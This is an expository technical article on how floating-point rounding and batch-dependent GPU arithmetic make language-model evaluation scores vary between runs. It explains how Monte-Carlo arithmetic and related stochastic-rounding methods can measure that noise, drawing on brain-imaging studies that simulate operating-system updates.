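# Using Monte-Carlo arithmetic to separate floating-point noise from real differences in AI evaluation scores

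## Why do two runs of the same evaluation give different numbers?

An evaluation of a language model is a set of test items and a rule for grading the answers. The score is a proportion, such as the share of mathematics problems the model solved or harmful requests it refused. The same model can score differently on the same items when somebody reruns the test, even with every deliberate source of randomness switched off. This makes it harder to tell whether a gap of a few points between two models reflects a difference in ability or safety, as people often assume. Part of the variation between runs comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits of each number, and the resulting error depends on the processor, the software, and even how many other requests the machine is handling.

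Monte-Carlo arithmetic measures the effects of rounding by adding random errors, about as large as rounding errors, to a program's calculations and running the program several times to see how much the results vary. Brain-imaging researchers have used it to reproduce the variation that operating-system updates cause in their results. Nobody appears to have published the same test for a language-model evaluation, although the rounding problem in those evaluations is well documented.

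### From logits to tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For every possible next token it computes a raw score, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support agent has four candidate next tokens: look up the order, escalate, ask for clarification, and deny the request. At a temperature of 1, their logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here the agent looks up the order. Users select greedy decoding by setting the temperature to zero, which programs treat as a special case because the formula for the probabilities would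 divide by zero.

With sampling, the program instead draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch of the interval contains it. A draw of 0.50 selects the lookup, while 0.70 selects the escalation, whose stretch runs from 0.637 to 0.839. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so at T = 2 the lookup's probability falls to 0.453. A fixed seed makes the sequence of draws repeatable.

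The random draws cause sampling noise in a score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, describe two common practices, which are to average the noise down over many runs or to avoid it with greedy decoding and a single run. Rounding error can still change the answer from greedy decoding, although evaluators who use a single run assume that the answer is always the same because there is no random step. Greedy decoding picks the token with the largest logit, so the effect of an error depends on the token margin, the difference between the two largest logits. In the toy case the margin is 1.15, and no rounding error will change the token. With a margin of 0.001, a very small error in either logit can change it.

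### Rounding, and why the order of addition matters

Computers hold most non-integers as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. A sign and an exponent set the scale, and a fraction holds the digits. The fewer bits the fraction has, the further apart neighbouring numbers lie. Three formats matter most for language models:

| Format | Stored fraction bits | Distance from 1 to the next larger number | Largest value |
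| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP32 | 23 | about 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 10 | about 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 7 | about 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

BF16 uses half as many bits as FP32 and covers almost the same range, but with fewer significant digits. Yuan and colleagues give the example of 1.00012, which FP32 stores with an error in the eighth decimal place, while BF16 and FP16 both round it to exactly 1.

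Adding numbers of different sizes loses digits too. Horace He illustrates this with decimal numbers of three significant digits in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but a computer that keeps only three digits stores 1250. The digits lost depend on which numbers are added first, so the order of addition can change the sum. Yuan and colleagues give an example in BF16 with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.

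- Add the small numbers first: 0.0016 + 0.0027 is about 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which lies between the BF16 numbers 1 and 1.0078 and slightly nearer the upper one. The result is 1.0078.
- Add 1 to the first number instead: 1.0016 rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which again rounds down. The result is 1.

In FP32 both orders agree for these numbers, but even there, adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders gives results that differ in the last bits. Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). The number of possible answers grows quickly with the length of the sum. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that cancel to exactly zero, shuffled them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. A language model adds up thousands of products for a single matrix entry, and does this in layer after layer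 to compute a logit.

### Why the order changes

This would not matter to an evaluator if the computer always added numbers in the same order. A popular explanation for why the order varies is timing. A GPU, the type of processor that runs most large models, divides a long sum among many cores working at once. If each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes (an "atomic add"), the order depends on which cores happen to finish first.

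He accepts that atomic adds make a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation such as a matrix multiplication, unpredictable, but disputes that they explain what users of language models see. As a first check, he multiplies the same two BF16 matrices of 2,048 rows and columns a thousand times on a GPU, and every product is the same, bit for bit. Most modern libraries combine the cores' partial sums in a fixed order, and the forward pass, which computes the next token's logits from a text, normally contains no atomic adds. This fits the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) lists four implementations of attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, and all four are deterministic in the forward pass. Three of them are not deterministic by default in the backward pass, which is needed only for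 training.

The batch varies between runs. A server that receives several requests at once stacks them into one matrix and processes them together. Each row of a matrix product is mathematically independent of the other rows, but the library chooses the order of addition according to the shape of the matrix. If there are too few rows to give every core whole sums to compute, the library may split each sum across cores and add the partial results at the end. It may also switch to a hardware instruction that adds in a different order. Each method gives the same result every time on identical input, but the methods round at different points.

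Standard kernels are not batch-invariant, meaning that the bits a request gets can depend on the size of the batch around it. Horace He multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the two results differed by as much as 1,669. The difference is this large because each output is a sum of 4,096 products as large as a million, but with exact arithmetic it would have been zero.

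The final factor is the server's load, which determines how many requests share a batch. The load depends on how many people are using the service, which a user can neither see nor control. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same requests in the same batches yield the same output, but any one user's results vary for no visible reason. The content of the other requests has no effect. When Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, changed the text of the other requests in a batch but kept their number the same, the original request's results never changed.

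### One prompt, a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab tested the diagnosis on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model. It requested 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The other differences appeared later. Once two completions differ in a single token, the model continues them from different contexts, and nothing forces their later text to match.

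The company then repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, and all 1,000 completions were identical. This makes the case persuasive, because these kernels remove exactly the suspected cause and the variation disappeared with it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a similar check with other software and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Over 50 trials with varying batch sizes, a single prompt produced three or four distinct outputs, depending on the attention kernel, and one set of prompts produced 18. In deterministic mode, every test produced only one distinct output. vLLM, a common open-source serving program, now also offers batch invariance as an option.

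Different texts can receive the same grade. Nobody graded the eighty different Feynman biographies, but a grader might well have passed them all. Differences in text matter to an evaluation when they cause a label flip, which is a change in an item's grade between two runs of the same model. A rounding difference causes a label flip only if it is large enough to change a token and the changed token alters the grade.

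Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the first of those steps. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16 over 32,640 next-token decisions, once with each sequence alone, again the same way as a control, and once in batches of 32. The control run produced the same tokens as the first run, while batching changed 62 of them, or 0.19%. All 62 had a token margin below 0.05 logits, although only 4.3% of all decisions were that close.

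The size of the error depended on the number format. The smallest non-zero change in the margin was 0.0625 logits in BF16, 8 times as large as in FP16. The FP16 change was 8,192 times as large as the FP32 change. These factors are 2³ and 2¹³, as expected from the formats' fraction bits (7 in BF16, 10 in FP16 and 23 in FP32). In this comparison, run on an NVIDIA L4 GPU, batching changed 320 tokens in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

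Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a change. In one BF16 run, the two leading candidates were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first run's lead of almost six percentage points corresponds to a margin of only 0.125 logits, which is a single BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

How often such changes affect the final grade depends heavily on the model and the task. In the worst case Yuan and colleagues measured, scores had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across hardware and batch settings.

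### Run, load and platform

"The results are not reproducible" can therefore describe three situations, and they call for different responses.

**The kernel's own output varies from run to run.** Some kernels give different bits for the same input on the same machine in the same batch, usually because they use atomic adds. Cankaya tested a range of models and found this behaviour only in some with integer-compressed weights. One was Qwen 3 8B in the GPTQ format, whose results repeated exactly with one kernel but not with another that uses atomic adds. According to *CUBLAS Library*, NVIDIA's manual for its matrix library, a given version returns the same bits at every run on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of processing units. The manual lists exceptions, such as when a program runs several streams of work on the GPU at once.

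**The result varies with load.** Thinking Machines Lab diagnosed this situation. Each batch size gives a fixed result, but the batch size changes with load, so the output looks random. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty say the error is better described as "a small set of arithmetic paths" than as noise. In one of their tests, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical error statistics, which suggests that the library used one plan for all three.

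**The result is stable on each platform but differs between platforms.** A platform here means the hardware, libraries, kernels, number format and batch settings together. Some differences are built into the chips. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, found that for 16-bit inputs the matrix units of NVIDIA's V100 add 4 products before rounding, those of the A100 add 8, and those of the H100 and B200 add 16. A sum of 64 products is therefore rounded 16 times on a V100 and 4 times on an H100, even when the software fixes its own order of operations.

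Other differences come from software. NVIDIA does not guarantee bit-identical results across versions of its library, nor does PyTorch across releases or platforms. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a driver update can also change the arithmetic, because the driver sometimes does the final translation into machine code.

Spreading the same model over more GPUs also has this effect. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that repeated runs of Qwen3-8B-Base on two GPUs matched bit for bit, but moving to four GPUs changed some of the greedy next-token predictions. The move changed 18 times as many predictions in the four-bit format MXFP4 as in BF16.

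Cankaya roughly ranks these influences by how much they change a model's internal values. Number format has the largest effect, followed by the attention implementation, the GPU model, and then a group of smaller effects that includes batch size. If the ranking holds more widely, the variation a user sees on a busy server is a poor guide to the effect of changing hardware.

Repeating an evaluation helps in the first two situations, unstable kernels and changing load. Both produce numerical noise, which is variation from rounding alone when the model, prompts, settings and seeds are all fixed. More runs under varied load will show the spread of this noise. A difference between platforms may instead be a platform shift, which is a fixed change in the expected score. Averaging more runs on one platform will not remove that shift.

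Identical scores from repeated runs can be misleading. With sequences of 512 tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no batch effect at any of the three batch sizes they tried. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 altered the margin at about 54% of decisions, while a batch of 32 altered none. Someone who had tested only the longer sequences would have concluded that the system was deterministic. Similarly, a laboratory that runs an evaluation on its own machines with fixed batches may get the same score ten times out of ten. All ten runs rounded the same way, so they don't show what the score would be on another GPU or under the next release of a library. To find out, the laboratory needs to use a second platform or deliberately perturb the rounding.

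## How does Monte-Carlo arithmetic measure rounding error?

Stott Parker, of the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced the method in 1997 in *Monte Carlo arithmetic*. The user runs the computation several times with random errors added and treats the outputs like repeated measurements of a physical quantity. The digits that agree across runs are significant, and the rest are noise.

### The size of the error

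The method rests on one function, which adds a random error to a number x. Denis, de Oliveira Castro and Petit (2015), in *Verificarlo*, give it as

inexact(x) = x + 2^(eₓ − t) · ξ.

- eₓ is the order of magnitude of x in binary. It equals ⌊log₂|x|⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, so 2^eₓ is the first power of two above |x|. For x = 20 it is 5, because 20 lies between 16 and 32.
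- t is the virtual precision, the number of bits at which the error enters.
- ξ is a random number between −1/2 and 1/2. Every value in that range is equally likely, and the program draws a new one each time.

The error grows with the size of the number, as real rounding errors do. FP32 has a precision of 24 bits, counting 23 stored fraction bits and a leading 1 that is not stored. With t = 24, the error on 20 is at most 2^(5 − 24)/2, or about one millionth. This is half the distance between neighbouring FP32 numbers at that size, which is the largest error that ordinary rounding can make. For 64-bit double precision, t is 53; for FP16 it is 11, and for BF16 it is 8. Lowering t by one doubles the error, so a user can also test how an FP32 program would behave with fewer bits.

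### Outputs, inputs or both

The errors can enter an operation x ∘ y (an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) at different points, which gives the method three modes:

- Random rounding perturbs the result: round(inexact(x ∘ y)).
- Precision bounding perturbs the inputs: round(inexact(x) ∘ inexact(y)).
- Full Monte-Carlo arithmetic does both: round(inexact(inexact(x) ∘ inexact(y))).

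At t = 24, random rounding changes an FP32 result only when the exact value falls between two numbers that FP32 can hold. *Verificarlo, Verrou, Interflop* (Petit, Oliveira and colleagues, 2019) adds 10.4 to 13,631,488 in FP32, which holds only whole numbers at that size. Ordinary arithmetic always returns 13,631,498. Three runs with random rounding returned 13,631,498, 13,631,499 and 13,631,498. The exact sum is 13,631,498.4, so over many runs about 40% of the results will be rounded up.

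Random rounding also makes the order of addition matter much less. In the earlier BF16 example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1, with random rounding at t = 8, either order can give 1 or 1.0078, and the mean over many runs is close to 1.004 for both. Parker calls such sums "statistically associative", meaning that different orders agree up to the standard error of the sum. This makes the method attractive to an evaluator, because the spread of the perturbed runs should cover the results that other orders of addition would give, without anyone having to try each order.

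Precision bounding detects cancellation, the loss of leading digits when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The subtraction itself may be exact, in which case random rounding does not change the result, but the remaining digits may still be mostly error from earlier rounding. The grant abstract for Parker's project, as listed by Grantome, uses the term "random unrounding" for the perturbation of inputs. The program treats every input as if an earlier step had rounded it, and fills in the missing digits at random.

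### A subtraction, worked through

Petit and colleagues use the subtraction 9,633,812 − 9,633,792 = 20 in FP32. Random rounding returns exactly 20 in every run. For precision bounding at t = 24, both numbers lie between 2²³ and 2²⁴, so eₓ = 24, the factor 2^(eₓ − t) is 1, and each input receives an error of up to one half in either direction. (FP32 could not hold these fractions, so the tool does the calculation at a higher precision and rounds at the end.) Suppose the random errors in five runs come out like this:

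| Run | Error in 9,633,812 | Error in 9,633,792 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.31 | −0.22 | 20.53 |
| 2 | −0.40 | +0.05 | 19.55 |
| 3 | +0.12 | +0.27 | 19.85 |
| 4 | −0.08 | −0.45 | 20.37 |
| 5 | −0.19 | +0.33 | 19.48 |

The mean μ is 19.96 and the standard deviation σ is 0.475. Parker's formula for the number of significant bits is

s = −log₂ |σ/μ|,

which here gives log₂(19.96/0.475), or about 5.4 bits. Base 10 in place of base 2 gives decimal digits, about 1.6 of them. With unlimited runs the standard deviation would settle at √(1/12 + 1/12) = 0.408 and s at 5.6 bits. The inputs carried 24 bits each, but they agree in roughly the first 19, and the subtraction removes those. At t = 20 the errors are 16 times as large and s falls by 4, to 1.6 bits. BF16 would store both inputs as the same number and return zero.

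If 9,633,812 and 9,633,792 are exact counts, their difference, 20, is also exact, and the estimate of 5.6 bits of precision is far too low. Precision bounding assumes that the inputs are inexact, which is usually true in the middle of a long calculation.

The estimate does well on a harder problem with a known answer. In *Confidence Intervals for Stochastic Arithmetic*, Sohier, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues (2018) solve two linear equations that can magnify a relative error about 250 million times. The exact solution is 2 and −2. In double precision, the computed value of the first unknown was correct to 28.8 bits, and Parker's formula gave 28.5 bits from 10,000 perturbed runs without using the exact solution. In single precision, ordinary arithmetic gives 1.33 and −1.00, which looks reasonable, but Petit and colleagues found from 1,000 perturbed runs that this answer had no significant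 digits.

### CESTAC and stochastic rounding

Monte-Carlo arithmetic is a form of stochastic arithmetic, which predates Parker's work. La Porte and Vignes introduced an earlier form, the CESTAC method, in 1974. *Synchronous stochastic arithmetic* (2019) describes how CESTAC rounds each inexact result up or down with equal probability, repeats the calculation a few times, and treats the digits common to all the results as reliable. Even a result only 1% of the way from one floating-point number to the next has a 50% chance of being rounded to the farther one. The error always falls on the last bit of the format, whereas Parker's method lets the user choose its position by setting t.

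CADNA, the best-known CESTAC library, performs each operation three times before moving to the next, instead of running the whole program three times. It can therefore flag an unstable operation when it happens, which is useful for debugging. According to Sohier and colleagues, CESTAC also measures a different quantity, the accuracy of the average of its samples, which improves with every extra sample. On the pair of linear equations, the CESTAC formula with 10,000 samples estimated that the average was accurate to 34.2 bits, when it was actually accurate to 31.0 and the ordinary result to 28.8. With three samples, the formula gave a safe estimate of 27.5 bits.

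Stochastic rounding is closer to Monte-Carlo arithmetic. *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, by Connolly, Higham and Mary, defines it as rounding to one of the two neighbouring numbers, with the nearer one proportionally more likely. Random rounding at the format's own precision does nearly the same thing, but people use stochastic rounding for a different purpose, which is to get better results from low-precision arithmetic, especially in neural networks. In ordinary BF16, a total that starts at 1 stays at 1 however many times a program adds 0.0027. With stochastic rounding, the total rises to the next number about one time in three, so it grows at the right average rate. Nicholas Higham's explainer *What is stochastic rounding* (2020) adds that the expected value of a computed inner product (a sum of products, the basic step of a matrix multiplication) equals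 the exact one. One run with stochastic rounding is enough to get a better answer, but measuring the uncertainty takes several runs because it is estimated from the spread of their results.

### Getting the errors into a program

Hardly anyone would rewrite a large program so that every addition calls a random-number generator. Two open-source tools do this automatically.

Verificarlo extends the LLVM compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions. It replaces each floating-point operation with a perturbed version after the compiler has finished most of its optimisations. The timing matters because optimisation can change the arithmetic. Denis and colleagues tested a summation routine that tracks and corrects its own rounding error. With aggressive optimisation, the compiler simplified the correction away. Verificarlo estimated the accuracy at 7.3 decimal digits without optimisation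 and 5.8 with it. CADNA and an earlier Monte-Carlo tool, which both work on the source code, each reported no difference in accuracy between the two versions.

Verrou needs no source code. It is built on Valgrind, a framework that runs and monitors compiled programs, and it intercepts floating-point operations as they occur. Users have also used it to find the causes of instability. Sohier and colleagues describe a test of code_aster, a structural-mechanics program from the French utility EDF, that passed on some hardware and failed on other hardware. Some perturbed runs under Verrou crashed. The developers traced the crashes to a line that checked whether two computed numbers were exactly equal to decide which formula to use. After fixing that line, they used Verrou to find the next weak spot, a sum of products. More careful summation raised the least accurate output from 19.7 to 21.7 significant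 bits, and the program then passed its tests.

Monte-Carlo arithmetic is slow. In 2015, Denis and colleagues measured 0.056 seconds for an ordinary run of a summation program and 6.5 seconds for a perturbed run under Verificarlo, more than a hundred times as long. But the perturbed runs are independent, so using 16 processor threads cut the time for 128 runs from 835 seconds to 54.

### How many runs are enough?

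Parker's s is estimated from a limited number of runs and by itself comes with no guarantee. Sohier and colleagues add a probabilistic guarantee. They compare a perturbed result X with a reference value x, such as the ordinary result or the mean of the runs. They define the number of significant bits with probability p as the largest k for which |X/x − 1| is below 2^(−k) with probability at least p.

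If the results follow a normal distribution centred on the reference, Parker's s holds with a probability of only 68%, since it corresponds to one standard deviation. To reach a higher probability p, the user subtracts a correction:

k = s − ½ log₂((n − 1)/χ²) − log₂ F⁻¹((1 + p)/2).

Here n is the number of runs and F⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the probability into a number of standard deviations. For 95% confidence, χ² is the value that a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom falls below 2.5% of the time. This term accounts for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from few runs. No minimum number of runs is necessary, but with few runs the formula gives fewer significant bits. For the five subtractions above, the estimate drops from 5.4 bits to 2.5.

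The distribution-free method assumes nothing about the shape of the results. The user counts the leading bits on which every run agrees with the reference. If agreement to that bit had a probability below p, then n agreements in a row would have a probability below pⁿ. Once pⁿ is no larger than α, the user can rule this out with confidence 1 − α. The number of runs must therefore satisfy

n ≥ ln α / ln p.

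| Method | Runs | Probability | Confidence | Significant bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 5 | 99% | 95% | s − 2.9 |
| Normal | 15 | 99% | 95% | s − 2.0 |
| Normal | 30 | 99% | 95% | s − 1.8 |
| Distribution-free | 29 | 90% | 95% | bits on which all runs agree |
| Distribution-free | 299 | 99% | 95% | bits on which all runs agree |
| Distribution-free | 1,058 | 99.5% | 99.5% | bits on which all runs agree |

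CADNA's three samples seem too few by this standard. Sohier and colleagues calculate that its estimate, when applied to a single result, holds with a probability of about 31% at 95% confidence. Subtracting one decimal digit from the estimate, as is usually advised, raises that probability above 99%.

The normal formula requires many fewer runs, but it can fail badly when small perturbations can lead a program to different outcomes. Sohier and colleagues simulated a straight column, clamped at both ends, under pressure from above. In the ordinary program, the column buckled the same way every time. In 100 perturbed runs, it buckled sometimes to one side and sometimes to the other, and at t = 50 its horizontal position had no significant digits. The vertical positions did not follow a normal distribution, so the normal formula overestimated their number of significant digits. The distribution-free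 estimate from 30 runs was about right at every point of the column except one. When they moved one point slightly sideways before the simulation, the column always buckled in the same direction, and 51 bits became significant.

When the margin between the top two tokens is small, rounding error can determine which one greedy decoding picks, much as a slight disturbance can determine which of two directions a straight column buckles in.

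### From digits to pass or fail

Significant digits suit a length or a temperature, but a pass or fail label has no digits to lose. Code a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and suppose that an item passes in a share q of the perturbed runs. The mean is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so Parker's formula becomes

s = ½ log₂(q/(1 − q)).

If a pass is coded as 1, an item that passes in 90% of runs has 1.6 significant bits. If a fail is coded as 1 instead, the same results give −1.6 bits. For an item that always gets the label 0, s is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The problem is milder for overall scores. With a standard deviation of one percentage point, a success rate of 80% has 6.3 significant bits and the corresponding failure rate of 20% has 4.3, so percentage points are the better unit for a score.

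For a single item, the useful quantity is the probability that the label flips, which can be defined in two ways. The first is the share of perturbed runs whose label differs from the ordinary run's. An item that passes in the ordinary run and in 90% of perturbed runs has a flip probability of 10%. The second is the probability that two independent perturbed runs give different labels. This is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of perturbed runs that pass, or 18% for the same item. The second definition is the relevant one for two laboratories that each ran the test once, if their platforms behave like independent draws.

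The distribution-free method from Sohier and colleagues also works for labels, because it already treats each bit as a yes-or-no question, though they applied their formulas to engineering simulations rather than labels. If an item's label never flips in 29 perturbed runs, its flip probability is below 10% with 95% confidence. Getting below 1% takes 299 runs without a flip. When flips do occur, the paper's approximate formula for mixed outcomes applies, and 3 flips in 30 runs put the probability below about 25%. Estimating the average flip rate for a whole test takes far fewer runs than this, because a test of 500 items yields 500 comparisons in every perturbed run.

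### Kahan's objection

The best-known critic of randomised rounding is William Kahan, the main architect of IEEE 754, the floating-point standard used by nearly all computers. "Roundoff may be accidental but never random", he writes in *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation?* (2006). The same inputs and instructions produce the same errors, and plots of those errors often show regular patterns.

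Kahan also objects to estimating the probability of a large error from the variance of a few runs. This relies on the central limit theorem, which needs many independent errors of similar size, but he argues that one or two rounding errors often cause most of the total error, even in a calculation with millions of them. His example is ProSolveur, a 1980s equation solver that used three randomly rounded runs in the manner of CESTAC. He gave it the same two equations three times, under different variable names. The exact value of one unknown was 12,582,909. ProSolveur displayed 1.3 × 10⁷ and 1.2 × 10⁷ for the first two copies, which was reasonable, but for the third it displayed 12,509,611, as if all eight digits were correct. The real error was about 57,000 times as large as the program's estimate. Only two rounding errors mattered, and each could go only up or down, so there was a 1 in 16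 chance that all three runs would round both of them the same way and agree perfectly.

Perturbed runs can also agree on a wrong answer. Kahan discusses a recurrence, due to Jean-Michel Muller, whose exact values approach 6 but which ends up at 100 on any computer with finite precision. When Petit and colleagues ran it under Monte-Carlo arithmetic, the perturbed runs agreed to 16 digits on the wrong answer after 30 steps. The problem was visible only in the intermediate results, since the runs had no digits in common at step 14.

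Parker's method avoids part of this criticism because it makes the errors in the perturbed runs random, rather than assuming that ordinary rounding errors are. It also does not require the results to follow a normal distribution. Connolly and colleagues proved the corresponding property for stochastic rounding, which is that the errors have a mean of zero whatever the earlier errors were. The ProSolveur failure came mostly from using three runs. With 30 runs, the chance that two such errors would repeat every time falls from 1 in 16 to less than 1 in 10¹⁷, and the distribution-free count does not use the central limit theorem. CESTAC is more vulnerable to the criticism. Denis and colleagues report that Chesneaux and Vignes defended its estimates as correct 95% of the time even when the assumptions fail, while Chatelin found that under conditions common in practice the confidence could not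 exceed 5%.

There is also some evidence that random models describe ordinary rounding well, even though it is deterministic. The experiments in *Tests of probabilistic models for propagation of roundoff errors* found that discrepancies were "both rare and mild". Constantinides, Dahlqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Rigorous Roundoff Error Analysis of Probabilistic Floating-Point Computations*, proved that when the inputs vary randomly, the rounding errors are generally close to uncorrelated with the inputs. The alternative, a guaranteed worst-case bound, is often useless at low precision. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, point out that the traditional bounds contain the factor nu/(1 − nu), where n is the size of the problem and u is the largest relative rounding error. Language models add up thousands of terms, but in BF16 u is 1/256, so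 the bound becomes infinite at 256 terms.

Frechtling and Leong (2014), in *MCALIB*, answer that Kahan is asking how badly a program could fail, while users of these tools are asking how many digits of its result they can normally trust. They built their tool for the second question. This distinction seems right, but perturbed runs can't certify that a result is correct, and Muller's recurrence shows that they can miss a wrong one. Kahan accepts that rerunning a calculation with perturbed rounding "makes sense" as a way to gauge its sensitivity, but he would rather use the standard's rounding modes, with one run that rounds everything up and another that rounds everything down. He also warns that some library functions, such as powers, work only if the rounding inside them is exactly what the programmer expected. A user can avoid breaking these functions by perturbing only the values they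 return.

An evaluator who compares two scores needs to know how far the score would move under another equally legitimate way of rounding. No exact arithmetic defines the "true" output of a language model, so bias towards a wrong answer, Kahan's main worry, matters less here. His point about patterns matters more, because a new GPU or library version applies one fixed pattern of rounding to every item instead of drawing its errors at random. Random perturbations could make the resulting change in the score look very unlikely, or exaggerate it. Finding out whether they do requires comparing perturbed runs with real changes of platform, because no theorem about random rounding settles it.

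## Does perturbing mathematical libraries reproduce real platform changes?

In brain imaging, changing the operating system can change an analysis program's results even when the program's code stays the same. In *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015) ran the same programs on two computing clusters, one with a core Linux library from 2006 and the other with one from 2013. A program that labels small structures deep in the brain gave different results on the two clusters for all 150 people in the study. Agreement, measured by the Dice coefficient (1 when two labelled regions coincide, 0 when they do not overlap), was above 0.9 for most structures, but the lowest score was 0.59.

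To find the cause, they recorded the programs' calls to the system's mathematical library, which computes functions such as exponentials, logarithms and cosines. In a program that classifies brain tissue, the two clusters agreed for the first 1.5 million calls. Then the FP32 exponential function returned different results for the same input, about 1.5405185. The older library returned 4.66700935 and the newer one 4.66700983, which are neighbouring FP32 numbers (Camarasu-Pop, *Lessons learnt with ReproVIP*). The true value, about 4.66700959, is almost exactly halfway between them, so the two results are about equally accurate.

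In the structure-labelling program, the two runs first differed by one bit in a cosine. Within about a million calls, they were calling different functions, probably because rounded values set the limits of some loops.

These findings suggested imitating an operating-system update by adding random errors to the mathematical library's results. In *Accurate simulation of operating system updates in neuroimaging using Monte-Carlo arithmetic*, Salari, Chatelain and colleagues (2021) built a tool to do this and compared its effects with those of real systems.

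### A wrapper around the library

The tool, fuzzy libmath, is a small library whose functions have the same names as those in the GNU mathematical library, the main one on Linux. A Linux setting called LD_PRELOAD loads it ahead of the original. When an analysis program asks for an exponential, the following happens:

1. The call goes to the fuzzy version of the function.
2. The fuzzy version passes the unchanged input to the original function, which computes the result as usual.
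3. The fuzzy version adds zero to that result. The addition gives Verificarlo, which built the wrapper, an operation to perturb.
4. The program receives the perturbed result.

Users do not have to modify or recompile the analysis program. The wrapper does not change the inputs or internal steps of the original functions, which avoids the problem Kahan warned of with library functions that depend on exact rounding. For example, random errors near a point where a function switches from one approximation to another could destroy every significant digit, which would not resemble the effect of an operating-system update. Perturbing only the output also lets the user control the size of the error that reaches the program.

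The wrapper is fast because it perturbs only the results of calls to the mathematical library, not the program's own additions and multiplications. An average run took 93 minutes with the wrapper and 69 without, although the program called it about 4 billion times. The drawback is that users must assume platform changes act mainly through the library.

### Choosing the virtual precision

Salari and colleagues tested the wrapper on the first stage of the image-processing pipeline of the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. This stage corrects distortions in the scans, separates the brain from the skull and aligns it with a standard template. They processed scans of 20 people on three Linux systems, CentOS 7, CentOS 8 and Ubuntu 20, each with a different version of the mathematical library. They also processed each person's scans twice on the same system to check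 that the pipeline used no random numbers.

All the perturbed runs used Ubuntu 20. Nobody knew beforehand which virtual precision t would imitate a change of system, so the researchers tried every odd value from 1 to 53. At each value they did three perturbed runs per person, to match the three real systems, which makes 1,620 runs in all. They then calibrated t as follows:

- For every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel), compute the number of significant bits across the three operating systems, using Parker's formula.
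- Do the same across the three perturbed runs at one value of t.
- Measure the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of numbers over all voxels and people.
- Repeat this for every t and keep the value with the smallest difference.

The best match was at t = 37, where a statistical test found no difference between the two distributions of significant bits for 15 of the 20 people. The errors also appeared in similar places, mainly at the borders between brain and skull and between the brain's lobes. Under both conditions, the images averaged 7.76 significant bits out of 24, or about 2.3 decimal digits.

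This is good evidence that the perturbed runs had the right overall spread, but it is weaker for any single voxel. Under a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation from three runs extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it, so the comparison works only because it pools a very large number of voxels. The researchers also chose t and judged the match on the same 20 people and three systems. A stricter test would have been to choose t on some systems and then predict the spread across others.

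### A match that hardly depends on t

The lack of a separate test matters less than it might, because the match was about equally good for every t from 21 to 53. Going from t = 53 to t = 37 makes each perturbation of a double-precision result 65,536 times as large, yet the spread of the final images barely changed. A user therefore doesn't need to find exactly the right t, but can also learn almost nothing from the value of 37 about the size of the errors that real updates introduce.

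Salari and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat region. The errors from real updates may be close to the smallest that double precision allows, or the pipeline may turn any small error into roughly the same final spread. The experiment's design suggests a third explanation. For every t above 24, the wrapper kept the virtual precision of single-precision functions at 24 and changed only that of double-precision functions. Single-precision functions made up about 12% of the calls, and Glatard and colleagues had found the original one-bit differences in them. If their errors caused most of the spread, changing t for the double-precision functions would have had little effect. Perturbing the two groups separately would show whether this was the case.

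The pipeline failed to finish for at least one person at every precision setting below t = 13, and about half of all the runs from t = 1 to t = 11 crashed. An evaluator would have to check that the program still works normally at a low t before using it to exaggerate small effects.

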